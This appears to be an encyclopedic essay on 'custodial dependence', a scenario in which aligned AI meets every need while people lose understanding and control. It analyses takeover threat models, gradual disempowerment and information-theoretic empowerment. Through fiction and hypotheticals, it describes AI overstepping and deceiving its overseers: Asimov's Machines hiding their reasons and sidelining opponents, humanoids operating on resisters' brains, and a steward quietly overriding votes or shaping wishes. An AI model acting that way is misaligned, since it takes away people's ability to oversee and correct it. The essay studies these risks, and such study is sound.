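# Aligned AI that meets every human need while people no longer understand or control the systems that run society

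## The scenario and where the idea comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day run most of a society's economy, government and culture well, while the people who live there can no longer understand or redirect the AI systems. In a town of forty thousand people, for example, these systems might order the food, staff the clinics, teach the children, decide civil cases and draw up the budget. The shops would be well stocked, and the courts would work quickly. If parents asked for a crossing outside the primary school, a machine would paint one within the week.

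Every year a little more of the town's budget goes to a storage site outside the town, and a resident who asks why gets a courteous, readable answer. Nobody on the council can tell whether the answer gives the real reasons, because the figures come from forecasts and contracts among thousands of AI systems in other towns, and no person has ever gone through them. The council still votes on the budget, but it last amended it eleven years ago, when a small change disrupted food deliveries and the councillors restored the old figures. They could legally try again, but they wouldn't know what to change, and the town couldn't feed itself for a week without the systems they would be changing.

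Custodial dependence, as used here, means that systems meet people's needs, but people cannot understand those systems, steer them, or practically do without them. The term applies only when all four conditions are true at once.

1. People have what they need, including food, housing, medical care and safety.
2. The AI systems are aligned: they do what people want, or what is good for them.
3. No human being understands the systems that run the economy, the state and culture.
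4. No person or group, however rich or highly placed, can redirect those systems.

Understanding a system is different from being able to control it. Most airline passengers don't know how a jet engine works, but engineers do, and the passengers can take a train instead. A prisoner may understand perfectly how the prison works and still be unable to leave. The people in the town live comfortably, but they neither understand nor control the systems that run it.

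Aligned AI and a powerless public may not be able to exist side by side. If the systems do what the residents want, then residents who want a different budget should get one. Much of the dispute over the scenario is about whether this objection holds, which depends on what "aligned" means.

### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned to the degree that it does what the people concerned want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same word to whole social systems such as markets and states. One of its examples is the coffee market, which is aligned with shoppers in rich countries because they can count on finding coffee, even though the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it are mostly looking after their own incomes. Alignment in this sense doesn't depend on whether a system is just. A market that reliably sells people what they want is well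 aligned with them even if some of what they want is ugly.

An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operators ask or intend, and welfare alignment if it tries to bring about what is good for people, whether or not they asked for it. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction, between an AI that efficiently carries out what people want and an AI that decides what would be good for them.

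Intent-aligned and welfare-aligned systems would act alike most of the time, but they differ when people want something that is bad for them. If the residents want to build houses on a flood plain, an intent-aligned system warns them and builds the houses if they insist. A welfare-aligned system may refuse, build somewhere else, or keep the proposal from reaching a vote. One problem with intent alignment is that the system's operators may not be the residents. A system that faithfully serves the company behind the town's clinics is intent-aligned regardless of what the patients think of it.

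People could lose control to either a welfare-aligned or an intent-aligned AI. A welfare-aligned AI could deliberately take control from people because it had concluded that they are better off without control. An intent-aligned AI would not do that over its operators' objections, so the loss would have to come gradually from people's own requests, each of them sensible, until nobody had the skill or authority to ask for a change of direction.

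### What people have handed over so far

No society is in this condition in 2026, though people have handed some tasks, such as driving a robotaxi, over to AI completely. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Waymo started within fixed boundaries in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out in a grid and the weather was predictably sunny. The cars were reliable enough to operate there, and Waymo used the data from those drives to train better models for harder places.

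Companies have released AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps for a user, with more abilities than people know what to do with, and the agents' reliability lags far behind those abilities. Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden AI takeover for now. He expects the gap to close, mostly because people will reorganize their work around what AI can do, and he worries about that change more than about an AI rebellion.

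A passenger in a driverless taxi already experiences a small part of the scenario. The ride is good, but the passenger could not explain how the car steers. Engineers can still take the car apart, a government can order it off the road, and the passenger can usually find another way home. Custodial dependence begins when a whole society has lost options like these.

### Three stories

The idea is older than the electronic computer. *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines people living underground, each alone in a room with buttons that summon food, clothing, music, a warm bath and the faces of friends. The main character, Vashti, wants a smaller bed but can't have one, because beds are the same size all over the world and a second size would require vast changes to the Machine.

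In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people lose their understanding of the Machine without any tyrant arranging it. Its designers left full directions when they died, and their successors each mastered a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole". A Central Committee announces each new development, but it is only yielding to pressures whose source nobody knows. Airships fly empty because it is easier to keep the service running than to stop it. When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, though that committee accepts no personal complaints. After a while she hears the fault as part of the melody.

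Then the Mending Apparatus itself breaks down. Nobody can repair it, the light and air fail, and the city dies. The story differs from custodial dependence because its people lose the comfort that the scenario assumes, and because the Machine has no purposes and so cannot be aligned in the way an AI can. But Forster shows how understanding can disappear through specialisation, without anyone taking it away. The ending also gives a reason to doubt that such a society could last, since people cannot repair what none of them understands. AI systems that maintained themselves would remove that weakness, leaving the question of what, if anything, would be wrong with a Machine that never stopped.

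By the 1940s writers had moved on to machines with purposes. Isaac Asimov's robot stories rest on his Three Laws of Robotics, stated in 1942. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm; it must obey people unless that would cause harm; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two rules. Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, published in Astounding Science Fiction in July 1947, features small black robots called humanoids, controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their order is similar: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Stoddard observes in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle rather than going back to the hostile robots of older fiction.

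The humanoids take the guarding literally. They come to the town of Two Rivers offering a free trial, and service to people who sign over their property. Underhill, who sells a clumsier make of robot, refuses because he wants to keep his business, but his refusal hardly matters. A customer wants her money back. One of his salesmen resigns because a humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. The bank has seen the humanoids' deposit and won't lend Underhill any more money. When he drives through a stop light, a humanoid police officer catches up with him. It has no interest in punishing him, and explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel.

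Later the humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor tries to destroy the central brain, fails, and comes back from surgery happy, with no memory of his earlier life. Williamson saw that "serve and obey" can conflict with "guard from harm", and he gave guarding priority, which leaves something like welfare alignment without intent alignment. A critic could answer that the humanoids lack even welfare alignment, because they mistake safety for a good life, and that forced surgery is a plain case of takeover. That seems right about the second half of the story, but the first half is harder to dismiss, because many people sign up gladly and ordinary competition ruins the man who won't.

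Asimov's own treatment is gentler and comes closer to the scenario than either of the others. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", set in 2052. Huge computers called the Machines direct the world economy and, according to Deseret News (2026), have ended shortages, waste, famine and unemployment. Earlier machines helped design them, so people cannot check them on their own (Shmoop, *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary*).

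Small things start to go wrong. World Steel produces too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and output drops at the Almaden mercury mines. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks the Machines why, and they answer only that the matter "admits of no explanation". He suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who hate taking instructions from a computer, is disobeying the Machines to discredit them, and he plans to outlaw the Society.

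Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains to him why disobeying the Machines does not work. When an executive departs from a Machine's instructions, the Machine uses that as data for the next problem. It can then judge how far and in which direction the executive will stray, and it adjusts its next answer so that the disobedience produces the best result. She concludes that the Machines caused the disruptions themselves. They serve humanity as a whole, and destroying them would damage the economy more than anything else, so they ease their opponents out of important posts while doing as little harm as they can. One man, for example, loses his factory but gets another job. The Machines do not explain their reasons because knowing them might make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and if her theory is right, the Machines will never confirm it.

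This story contains all four parts of the scenario, and the Machines hide their reasons and block interference because they are looking after people. It shows that the parts are compatible, at least where the AI aims at welfare rather than obedience, though a story cannot show that any of this is likely.

Byerley protests that "Mankind has lost its own say in its future". Calvin answers that it never had any, since economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always decided. She has a point that people never had much control. But they could learn about weather and markets and gain some ground against them, as farmers did by digging wells against drought. By Calvin's own account, the Machines, unlike a drought, study what people do and adjust to cancel their efforts, so Byerley's contemporaries get the planned result whatever they do.

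### From Minsky's pets to gradual disempowerment

Twenty years later, the idea appeared as a forecast in *Life* magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only if the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

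In the article, the famous line about pets follows a warning about a computer that puts its own efficiency above its ethical obligations, so the line describes something closer to takeover than to faithful service. Other passages fit custodial dependence better. AI experts told Darrach that as economies grew more complicated, planners in government and industry would gradually give computers nearly complete control of the economy. Asked why people could not just unplug a machine that got out of hand, Minsky said that switching off a system that runs a country's entire economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He was badly wrong in expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but his point about unplugging does not depend on the date. Half a century later, Sparrow took up the remark about pets to argue that even a kind owner's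 pet is not free.

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version of this worry its current name, gradual disempowerment. They meant a stepwise loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. They argue that institutions have served people because they needed people's work and thought. They describe two forms the loss could take in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an apparently wealthy world. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off through shares, redistribution or a basic income, but lose their share of influence. The growth and prosperity around them may hide this loss.

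Relative disempowerment is close to what happens in the town. But Kulveit and colleagues expect an economy without human workers to gradually stop serving human wants, until almost all activity might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that mean nothing to people. In the town, the residents have lost control of the systems, but the systems still give them what they want.

The paper also appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. By October 2026, the general press was using the term "gradual disempowerment". In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Shaun Raviv reported that researchers want preparations to begin now, and that one of them calls it "a civilization-scale problem".

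## How this differs from AI takeover and from rule by a few people

A society could lose control of its future because AI systems seize power, because a few people seize power with AI's help, or because AI makes the world too complicated for anybody to direct. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) mentions all three at the outset but gives the third two sentences before turning to takeover. Its distinctions between kinds of disempowerment are still useful for understanding custodial dependence, because they separate losses that people tend to treat as one.

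### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales starts from the idea that one party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Such power can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Power over people is domination when it is illegitimate.

Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement means that humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. It comes in degrees, and it can happen to people who are otherwise doing well.

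The residents of the town in the opening example are completely disenfranchised, because neither they nor anyone else can redirect the systems. They are not incapacitated, at least if a life can be meaningful without a say in public affairs. People can disagree about whether the systems dominate them, because that depends on what makes power illegitimate.

Bales stays mostly neutral on that question but reports several answers. One view, which the philosopher Amy Allen discusses, is that power over people amounts to domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit, so a welfare-aligned AI doesn't dominate anyone. A more lenient view requires only that people in fact benefit, whatever the holder's motive. The philosopher Philip Pettit's view is stricter, counting the ability to interfere as domination even if the holder never uses it. By that standard, the systems seem to dominate the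 town's residents, who have no way to hold them accountable. Bales notes a possible exception, since AI systems might build institutions among themselves that limit what any of them can do to people. Whether such limits could make people free is part of a larger debate about kind masters.

### What takeover requires

The best-known argument for takeover comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the world by 2070:

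1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

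The argument for custodial dependence doesn't rely on the claims about misalignment and power-seeking that Thorstad disputes. He grants that power is useful for many goals. But money would be useful for many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to care remarkably little about people to disempower all of them in pursuit of its other aims, and Thorstad argues that neither the leading informal argument nor a leading mathematical one shows that AI systems will care so little. If he is right, takeover is less likely, but custodial dependence is as likely as before. Better alignment techniques would also make takeover less likely without making custodial dependence less likely.

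Bales ends with ten claims that matter to the case for takeover. Three of these are that some AI systems will have goals vast in scale and duration, that people will lack enough control over those goals to make them good for humanity, and that force will work better for the systems than trade. Custodial dependence requires none of these three claims and contradicts the second. Both scenarios assume that people will voluntarily hand substantial power to AI.

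The common phrase "loss of control" does not distinguish between these outcomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it both when people passively cede control and when AI systems actively undermine it, if there is no clear way to regain control. A warning about loss of control may therefore concern either outcome, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

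### Rule by the AI's operators

Alignment protects people from an AI with alien goals, but it can give enormous power to whoever sets the goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops Simon Friederich's argument for this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that is better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work. According to the argument, a fully aligned AGI does what its operators want. If it is capable enough to dominate humanity, its operators can use it to do so by force, in secret, or by manipulating people into accepting them as leaders. The AGI must be aligned with them to a considerable degree, because they need it to follow their orders.

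Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI being "aligned" doesn't by itself mean its operators can use it to exploit other people. That depends on whose goals the AI shares. If it serves everyone whose interests count morally, the operators have nobody left to exploit. They still think the danger is real in practice, because every group has an incentive to align an AGI with itself, and the techniques that make AI systems helpful work for both good and bad purposes. With current language models, a tiny amount of further training can overwrite the behaviour a company trained into them.

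They also distinguish an AI that shares people's goals at one moment (static alignment) from one that keeps up as those goals change (dynamic alignment). A dictator needs the dynamic kind, because a long campaign fails if the AI is still pursuing old aims. The town's residents need it too. An AI that served everybody's wishes as they stood on a single day would be a poor tool for a dictator, but it might be just as unresponsive to the residents a generation later.

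### Loss of influence with and without want

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is the scenario most similar to custodial dependence. It can leave people comfortable (relative disempowerment) or destitute (absolute disempowerment).

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the comfortable version with the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art than before, and ties between tribes are stronger, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise become more vibrant than ever while AI mostly shapes the world around it.

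People could become destitute if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as total output rises. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive, because serving AI systems pays better. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could stay cheap.

The division between absolute and relative disempowerment is not perfectly clean. Under absolute disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues also describe people who have no meaningful part in economic decisions, and compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". That fits the town rather well, except that the town's systems are aligned and so feed the residents for their own sake, not for the benefit of someone like the farmer. If the two categories differ in whether basic needs are secure,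 custodial dependence is the extreme case of relative disempowerment, in which people keep their comforts but have no influence left.

| Outcome | Are needs met? | Are the AI's goals misaligned? | Did anyone intend it? | Who steers? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | Probably not, unless comfort suits the AI | Yes | The AI systems, but no person | The AI systems | Only against systems that resist |
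| A small group ruling through obedient AI | If the rulers choose | Not from the rulers' point of view | Yes, the rulers | The rulers | Easily by the rulers, hardly by anyone else |
| Gradual disempowerment ending in want | No | Not necessarily, but markets and states are misaligned | No | No person; competition drives events | Probably not |
| Custodial dependence | Yes | No | Usually not, though a welfare-aligned AI might | No person; the AI systems set the course | Not at present; perhaps later, at great cost |

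### Hard cases

An AI might seize power for its own purposes and still leave people comfortable. Bales imagines AI systems that take over the rest of the galaxy but leave Earth to its inhabitants. They might leave Earth alone because they care slightly about people, or because people have weapons destructive enough to make taking it not worth the risk. Humanity would have no say in most of what happened in the Milky Way, but it would still run its own planet, so this isn't custodial dependence.

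If the misaligned AI also ran Earth, and ran it pleasantly, daily life might look exactly as it does in the town. It would still be takeover, because the AI took power against people's wishes and its goals are not theirs. If it keeps people comfortable only because doing so takes few resources, it may stop when circumstances change, for example when energy becomes scarce. An aligned system would go on looking after them even if its other projects suffered. Until such a change, residents who don't understand the systems might be unable to tell which kind they live under.

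A population could also vote by a large majority to hand over its government to an AI. If voters can take the government back at the next election, and could run the country afterwards, they have delegated the work of governing but kept control. If they can't do both, and the other conditions hold, they are in custodial dependence, because the term describes people's position, however they got there. A vote strengthens the case that the AI's power is legitimate, as the players' consent does for the coach. But a player can leave the team, while the voters' grandchildren would live under a decision they had no part in.

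The plan humanity voted for gives no influence to anyone born later, though the generation that wrote it does seem to be steering through it. Bales allows something similar in a footnote about extinction: if people left a plan for AI systems to carry out after they were gone, humanity would in a sense be directing civilisation.

In a third case, ten people hold the controls, which is rule by a few even if they are kind and everyone else is well cared for. Bales's concept of disenfranchisement excludes even a world that runs on "the dictatorial whims of a single human", because a human still shapes it. Life under the ten might feel just like custodial dependence to everyone else, but the ten can change their minds, quarrel, listen to a petition or die, and any of these could change the course of events.

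However, the ten must really be in control. If they issue orders whose effects they can't foresee, and withdraw those orders whenever food deliveries falter, they have no more control than the town council. Ten people who have the passwords to a system but can't redirect it are in custodial dependence like everyone else.

### Low influence and permanent loss

Carlsmith's last claim, that full disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, needs a separate argument. Thorstad notes that several of the kinds of disempowerment Bales describes could be far less severe than that.

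Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. It divides these risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation; flawed realization, in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way; and subsequent ruination, in which good prospects are later lost permanently. Custodial dependence would most naturally fall under flawed realization. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures, including one where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value.

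Both definitions require permanence because the loss of the future sets these catastrophes apart. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because the smaller war's survivors could still have a history lasting a billion years. By the same reasoning, a century in which people had little influence would be a serious loss, but people could still regain influence in later centuries. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* makes a similar distinction for individuals, counting a lifetime prison sentence among the harms from which a person cannot recover.

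Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this distinction directly to human influence over AI. They use two quantities. *H* describes how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is a probability:

*Q* = P(people keep or regain meaningful influence | *F*)

Here *F* is a specified process, such as the gradual transfer of government decisions to AI. The probability of permanent loss given *F* is 1 − *Q*.

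Two towns could both have an *H* of 0.1 but very different prospects. In one, retired engineers teach apprentices to run the waterworks and food depots by hand, and *Q* might be 0.9. In the other, nobody has learned those jobs for two generations, and *Q* might be 0.1. These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale for *H*. They also don't specify how influence is divided among people, so *H* alone doesn't distinguish a democracy from rule by ten people.

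Neither a low *H* nor a low *Q* establishes that the loss is permanent. A low *Q* is a forecast, and anyone who claims that people can never recover their influence has to explain why no realistic way of recovering it would work. The town council's eleven years without an amendment would be weak evidence for that claim. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly distinguishes cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. Custodial dependence could be of either kind. People who can't practically do without a system today might be able to after thirty years of training and stockpiling, if the system allowed it. Their condition would then be grave but not existential.

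Sienicki and Sienicki also show how risk estimates can miss the permanent version. Let *E* be an existential outcome and *C* a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI. The total risk is then:

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* without *C*)

Counting only the outcomes that follow a disaster amounts to setting the last term to zero. That term would include custodial dependence that became permanent without a disaster.

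The loss must also be drastic, which makes the comfortable town hard to classify. Bostrom reserves the category for "crushing" harm, meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and the residents have suffered neither. Kulveit and colleagues would still count their condition as an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody lived worse than people do now, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources toward goals it chose.

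The residents' contentment doesn't settle the matter either. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, that some people want and that most people want. If custodial dependence is bad enough to be a dystopia at all, it could be the first kind when people drifted into it and the third when they handed over control by popular vote.

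Whether a future is bad enough to count as a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible total happiness, might call a future dystopian even if everyone lived forever as well as the most privileged people do today, because much more happiness was possible. The same utilitarian would not object if AI systems created the extra happiness, whether or not humans had a say.

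## What it means for people to be in control

The council in the opening example votes on its budget every year, and the residents are free to ask questions, so it takes care to say what they have lost. Warnings about AI often mention loss of control without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition meant to apply to a person, a company, a state or humanity as a whole.

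### Setting and getting goals

They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals" for short. A goal is any state of the world that somebody wants. Only attainable goals count, so people haven't lost control just because they can't travel faster than light or count on winning the lottery.

For people to control an outcome, it must also depend on what they want. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but they don't control the sunrise, because it happens whatever they do. Likewise, the people of the town want to eat and do eat, but that isn't enough to show control. If the same lorries would have brought the same food even if the residents had wanted something else, the residents don't control their food supply.

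A provider can reduce people's control just by meeting their needs before they ask, though this can seem perverse. A tenant whose landlord sets the heating perfectly and locks the dial is as warm as a tenant who can turn the heating down, but only the second tenant controls the temperature of the flat.

According to Chin and colleagues, being in control takes four things:

1. People can set goals, and can drop or replace them later. A job seeker whose applications keep failing may send more of them, or may decide to retire early instead.
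2. They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Whoever decides needs a good enough model of the surroundings to predict what an intervention will do.
3. Their responses are strong and varied enough to deal with whatever disturbs the plan, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does one that checks the temperature once a year.
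4. The goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, though it needn't care whether they also want to learn the guitar.

The town clearly meets only the last requirement, because its AI systems are aligned by assumption. The councillors may want to spend less on the storage site, but they can't tell whether that goal is attainable. They can't trace the figures or predict what an amendment would do, so their loop doesn't work. They also have no way to cope if deliveries falter. On this account, alignment is one of four requirements for control, and a society could meet it without meeting the other three.

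### Control without commanding the AI

Most definitions of AI loss of control are about people failing to constrain the AI. Chin and colleagues instead start from what people want to do, such as eat, have shelter and enjoy their lives. Power over other things helps with this but is not enough on its own. For example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

They conclude that people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without controlling each sheep, and the delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding how each driver takes a corner. Giving up control of details can even help people achieve larger goals. For example, a manager who dictates every step to a team of researchers may never get the solution they would have found on their own.

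People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, judges can no longer reliably decide cases fairly and on time.

People can do without control of the AI itself only if they have some other hold over it or an alternative to it. The shepherd relies on the dog's training, and the company relies on pay, rules and the option of hiring someone else. If AI systems produce the town's food, the residents can control their food supply only if they have a comparable hold over those systems or another source of food, and in custodial dependence they have neither.

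### A passenger, a monarch and a satisfied owner

Chin and colleagues distinguish between being in control in general and being in control of one particular goal. A woman who buys a plane ticket to Lisbon doesn't choose the route or the altitude, and she couldn't land the plane. But she picked Lisbon, she would have ended up in Oslo if she had picked Oslo, and she can count on arriving, so she is in control of where she spends the weekend. She can't reset that goal during the flight, because the plane will go to Lisbon even if she changes her mind, but she agreed to this and it lasts only a few hours. If the plane never landed and nobody aboard could change its course, she would be in custodial dependence, even if all her needs were met.

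A constitutional monarch might sign every bill that parliament passes, in a country where no bill becomes law without her signature. Whether she controls anything depends on what would happen if she refused. If parliament would drop the bill, she has a real power that she has never used. If parliament would replace her within the week and pass the bill anyway, she can't change the outcome. Her record of signing every bill would be the same in both cases. Even a veto that worked would give her only narrow control, because she could block a law but couldn't obtain one she wanted. The town council is in a similar position when it approves the old figures each year, except that it refused once, and food deliveries suffered.

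Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the company Safe Superintelligence, raised a harder case when he spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025. He imagined a future in which every person has a powerful AI that does their bidding. The AI earns money for its owner, argues for the owner's needs in politics, and writes a little report on what it has done. The owner answers, "Great, keep it up." Sutskever's worry was that this owner is "no longer a participant", which he called a precarious place to be. (His own remedy, which he said he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI.)

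People often stop taking part in something without losing control of it. The owner may well be in control by the set-and-get definition. Suppose she wrote back telling the AI to stop lobbying for lower taxes and get the school a new roof, and a year later the school had one. She would be like a shareholder with an excellent manager.

It is less clear where her next goal would come from. Everything she knows about the AI's work comes from a report the AI wrote, so the AI does her sensing as well as her deciding and intervening, and she has no independent way to notice that something has gone wrong. Her neighbours' AIs are lobbying too. The school's future may depend on bargaining among millions of AIs, each loyal to its owner, and her instruction might change nothing. A single voter among millions doesn't decide a budget either, but voters who notice a problem can organise. The AIs' owners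 could too, if enough of them read the reports closely and still knew how to get something done without the AIs. This kind of control seems precarious because it depends on abilities nobody is using.

### Influence measured in bits

In each of these cases, control depends on what would happen if somebody chose differently. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), proposed a way to measure this. They were looking for a single drive that would serve any animal or robot. A bacterium does better with more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status and a person with more money, partly because each then has more options. Strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly once players saw the value of having more moves available.

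Counting the available actions isn't enough, because different actions may lead to the same result, and one action may lead to different results on different days. Klyubin and colleagues therefore borrowed a tool from the theory of communication. They treat a person's choice as a message and the later state of the world as the signal that arrives. The mutual information I(*A*; *S′*) is the amount that the later state *S′* reveals about the choice *A*. Its unit is the bit, which is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Empowerment is the largest value that this can reach over all the ways a person might spread their choices among the options:

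Empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of I(*A*; *S′*)

In the original version, *S′* is what the person or robot can later perceive. The measure therefore covers both having influence and being able to sense it, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain. A council vote would add nothing to the measure if no councillor could ever detect its effects.

Suppose the town has money for one project, and the residents choose among a clinic, a pool, a library and a park. If they always get what they choose, anyone who sees the finished project knows which one they picked. Two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four options, so the residents' empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

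Now suppose a steward builds the clinic whatever the residents choose, because it would do the most good. Say the clinic is worth 9 points of welfare, the pool 6, the library 5 and the park 4. Left alone, the residents would pick each equally often, so their average welfare would be 6. The steward raises it to 9. But no one could tell from the finished clinic what the residents had chosen, so their empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.

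A steward might also obey only most of the time. Suppose only the clinic and the pool are on the ballot, and the steward builds the winner nine times in ten and the loser otherwise. Full obedience would give the residents 1 bit of influence. Here, seeing what was built still leaves −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about the vote. The residents keep about 0.53 bits, so overruling them one time in ten removes nearly half their influence.

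How much empowerment people lose depends on how the steward overrules them. If it built nothing the tenth time, everyone would know that it had ignored the vote, and their empowerment would be 0.9 bits. By this measure, people lose much less when the steward openly refuses than when it quietly substitutes another choice.

### What the bits leave out

The calculation takes the list of options as given, so the residents would still have 2 bits even if the steward had picked the four projects out of fifty because they suited its own plans.

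*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how a robot that maximises a person's empowerment can leave them unable to reach any goal. It compares two ways a robot might treat a person who has one of four possible goals and three turns to act. In the first, the robot blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the second, the robot makes all four goals achievable. The person can reach any one of them on any of the three turns, or never, which makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches because they give more bits. Residents who can order hundreds of different dinners but can't affect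 the budget are in a similar position to the person with the switches.

People can score high on this measure without even getting what they ask for. If the steward built the clinic whenever the residents voted for the pool, and vice versa, anyone who knew about the swap could still work out the vote from the building, so the residents would score a full bit. They could get what they wanted by voting for the opposite, but only if they found out about the swap.

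Empowerment also doesn't measure who shaped people's wishes. Suppose the steward spends a year persuading everybody to want the clinic, then honours their unanimous vote for it. With four options, empowerment stays at 2 bits, because it is calculated from all the ways people could vote, not from how they do vote. Calculating the information from their actual votes would give 0, because the result was certain beforehand. But both values would be the same in a town where everyone had wanted a clinic all along for good reasons of their own, so neither can be used to tell whether a town was manipulated.

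Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, fix some of this by counting the goals people can achieve. For each goal *g* that a person might have, *C*(*g*) is the chance that they would reach it if they tried. In the refined version of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which also lowers *C*(*g*) for delay, a person's power at the recommended setting is:

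Power = log₂ of the sum of *C*(*g*)² over all possible goals

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to goals that people can achieve reliably. Someone who can be sure of achieving either of two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, and so has a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals they pick, has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. When the steward always builds the clinic, only one of the four goals is achievable, so the residents' power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The switchboard and the swapped ballot are at the bottom of the scale because in both cases no goal is achievable.

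Someone still has to write the list of goals, and a designer could leave out the awkward ones. The problem of AI shaping people's wishes also remains. Heitzig and Potham deliberately ignore what people currently want, because goals change and are hard to infer, so a goal that an AI talked someone into counts the same as any other.

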